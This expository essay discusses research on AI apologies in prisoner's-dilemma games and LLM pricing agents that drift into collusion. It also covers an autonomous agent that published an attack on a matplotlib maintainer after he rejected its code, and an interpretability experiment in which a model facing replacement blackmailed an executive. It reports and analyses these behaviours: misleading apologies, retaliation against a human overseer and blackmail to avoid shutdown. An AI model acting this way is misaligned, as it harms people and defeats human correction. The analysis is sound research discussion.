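*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an apology from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3 predicts the model's next move. Newer models have overtaken several of these too.

In each trial, two copies of one model were first told how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. Each then saw the other's decision and message and chose its next move. Payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In most trials, the prompt also described one earlier round and who had apologised after it. Each of the study's 8,640 records was a separate invented scenario, not part of a continuing game.

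GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. When they could see the earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting the other player than after being exploited, and Gemini 97 points more often. The difference was 14 points for Claude, while Mistral apologised slightly more often after being exploited.

Apologies also predicted different behaviour in different models. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated next in 73% of the trials where it apologised and 41% of those where it didn't. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the trials where it apologised and 94% of those where it didn't, which is the opposite of what an apology from a person would suggest.

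In another 480 trials, a model that apologised could also take on some of the other player's penalty. The next table covers the trials in which the model had just exploited its partner. All four models apologised in every one of these trials.

| | Apologies with compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation | Mutual cooperation after words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | One trial only |
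| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No trials |

Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. Its partner usually defected after a purely verbal apology and always cooperated after one with compensation, which is consistent with the partner treating compensation as better evidence than words. Gemini's compensation averaged 5 points. Since the penalties had been 0 and 10, transferring 5 points left both players with a penalty of 5, which Gemini described in one message as sharing the penalty equally.

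With Claude, cooperation was less common after compensation. The models chose when to pay, so these comparisons don't show what effect compensation had. The transfers also didn't affect any final score, because the trial ended with the next move.

The clearest mismatch between words and moves came from Mistral. When its partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials of the compensation experiment and wrote of rebuilding trust. It paid nothing and then defected in all 30, while its partner cooperated in 21. Its moves alone amount to retaliation. Some of the other mismatches suggest confusion rather than the deception a human reader might see in Mistral's messages.

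The prompt called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A, even though mutual defection increased both players' penalties in every version of the game. In one trial, it made this proposal and paid 2 points as a goodwill gesture, and then both players defected. Claude kept its word and sounded conciliatory, but it had proposed the wrong move. This error might have been harder to notice if the options had been labeled "cooperate" and "defect".

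The models also differed in how they responded to being exploited. In the compensation experiment, a copy of Mistral that had just been exploited defected next in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. Tit for tat would have defected in all 60.

### Setting prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 act as sellers and set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Unlike Calvano and colleagues' programs, which had to learn by trial and error in the market, these agents started with what they had learned from text.

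The instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording substantially changed how high prices went. The researchers identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices. An agent that avoids undercutting because it expects a price war has been deterred, whether or not its rival would start one. As with the simpler pricing programs, this does not show whether undercutting for longer would be profitable.

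### A rejected contribution

A case outside the laboratory occurred in February 2026, when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the request because the project required a human contributor who understood the change. He described the case in a series of posts beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

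The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. It had looked through his past contributions to argue he was a hypocrite, and claimed he had rejected the code out of insecurity and fear of competition. It called the decision discrimination and presented itself as the victim of an injustice. After Shambaugh replied publicly, it posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

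The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh, who published the operator's account. The operator called the project a social experiment, said the agent ran with little supervision, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's standing instructions, kept in a personality file, were to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know where some of the lines had come from. Outsiders cannot fully verify this account, but Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely made the attack without being told to.

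If a person had written the post, we would probably call it revenge, because it responded to a perceived wrong, targeted the individual responsible, and was written in terms of what people deserve. But the agent's wording is weak evidence of why it wrote the post, for the reasons the apology study illustrates.

The post could also have been a way to get the agent's code accepted, which was its task. Public criticism might have led the maintainers to reconsider or made others slower to reject its work, and an agent could apply such pressure without resentment. But the attack was a poor way to pursue that goal. Like the AI that retaliates without allowing for the onlookers' double standard, an agent that publicly insults a volunteer makes other maintainers less willing to deal with it.

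A third possibility is that the agent was playing a role. Programmers whose contributions were rejected have written many angry posts online, often accusing maintainers of gatekeeping. When an agent instructed to stand its ground has a contribution rejected, such a post is a likely continuation, as is an apology after a public backlash. This reading explains the style and sequence of events better than the other two, but it doesn't exclude them, since an agent may pursue a goal by playing a role.

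Researchers could test these readings by repeating the situation with a different personality file, or with a decision that pressure could not reverse. An agent seeking acceptance should give up when the decision cannot be reversed. An agent that wanted revenge or was following a familiar script would not, so researchers would need to vary the script as well. A single uncontrolled episode cannot show which reading is right, though the damage to Shambaugh's reputation was the same under all of them.

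### Emotion concepts inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern to test whether it affected what the model did.

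In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model sometimes blackmailed the executive. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made blackmail more common, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it less common.

A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but with a strong increase the model tended to tell the whole company about the affair. Blackmail works only while the affair is secret, so the model gave up its means of preventing the replacement. This resembles the earlier theft example, in which anger made B retaliate contrary to its other interests, though here the pattern came largely from human writing.

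The experiment shows that concepts such as anger can influence a model's choices as well as its vocabulary, but not that the model feels anger or wants anyone to suffer. The same patterns are active when the model writes about a fictional character's emotions, which suggests that they represent whatever emotion fits the text at that moment, not a lasting mood of the model's own. The researchers produced the strongest effects by intervening, so those effects don't show how often anger drives a model's behaviour in ordinary use.

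Similar measurements could help interpret cases like the matplotlib one. If weakening the anger pattern stopped an agent from writing such an attack but didn't change its efforts to get the code accepted, the attack would depend on more than the goal of getting the code accepted. The agent could still be playing an angry character, however. To show that the motive was the agent's own, researchers would have to find that the tendency persisted across roles, including roles in which a person would have let the matter drop.
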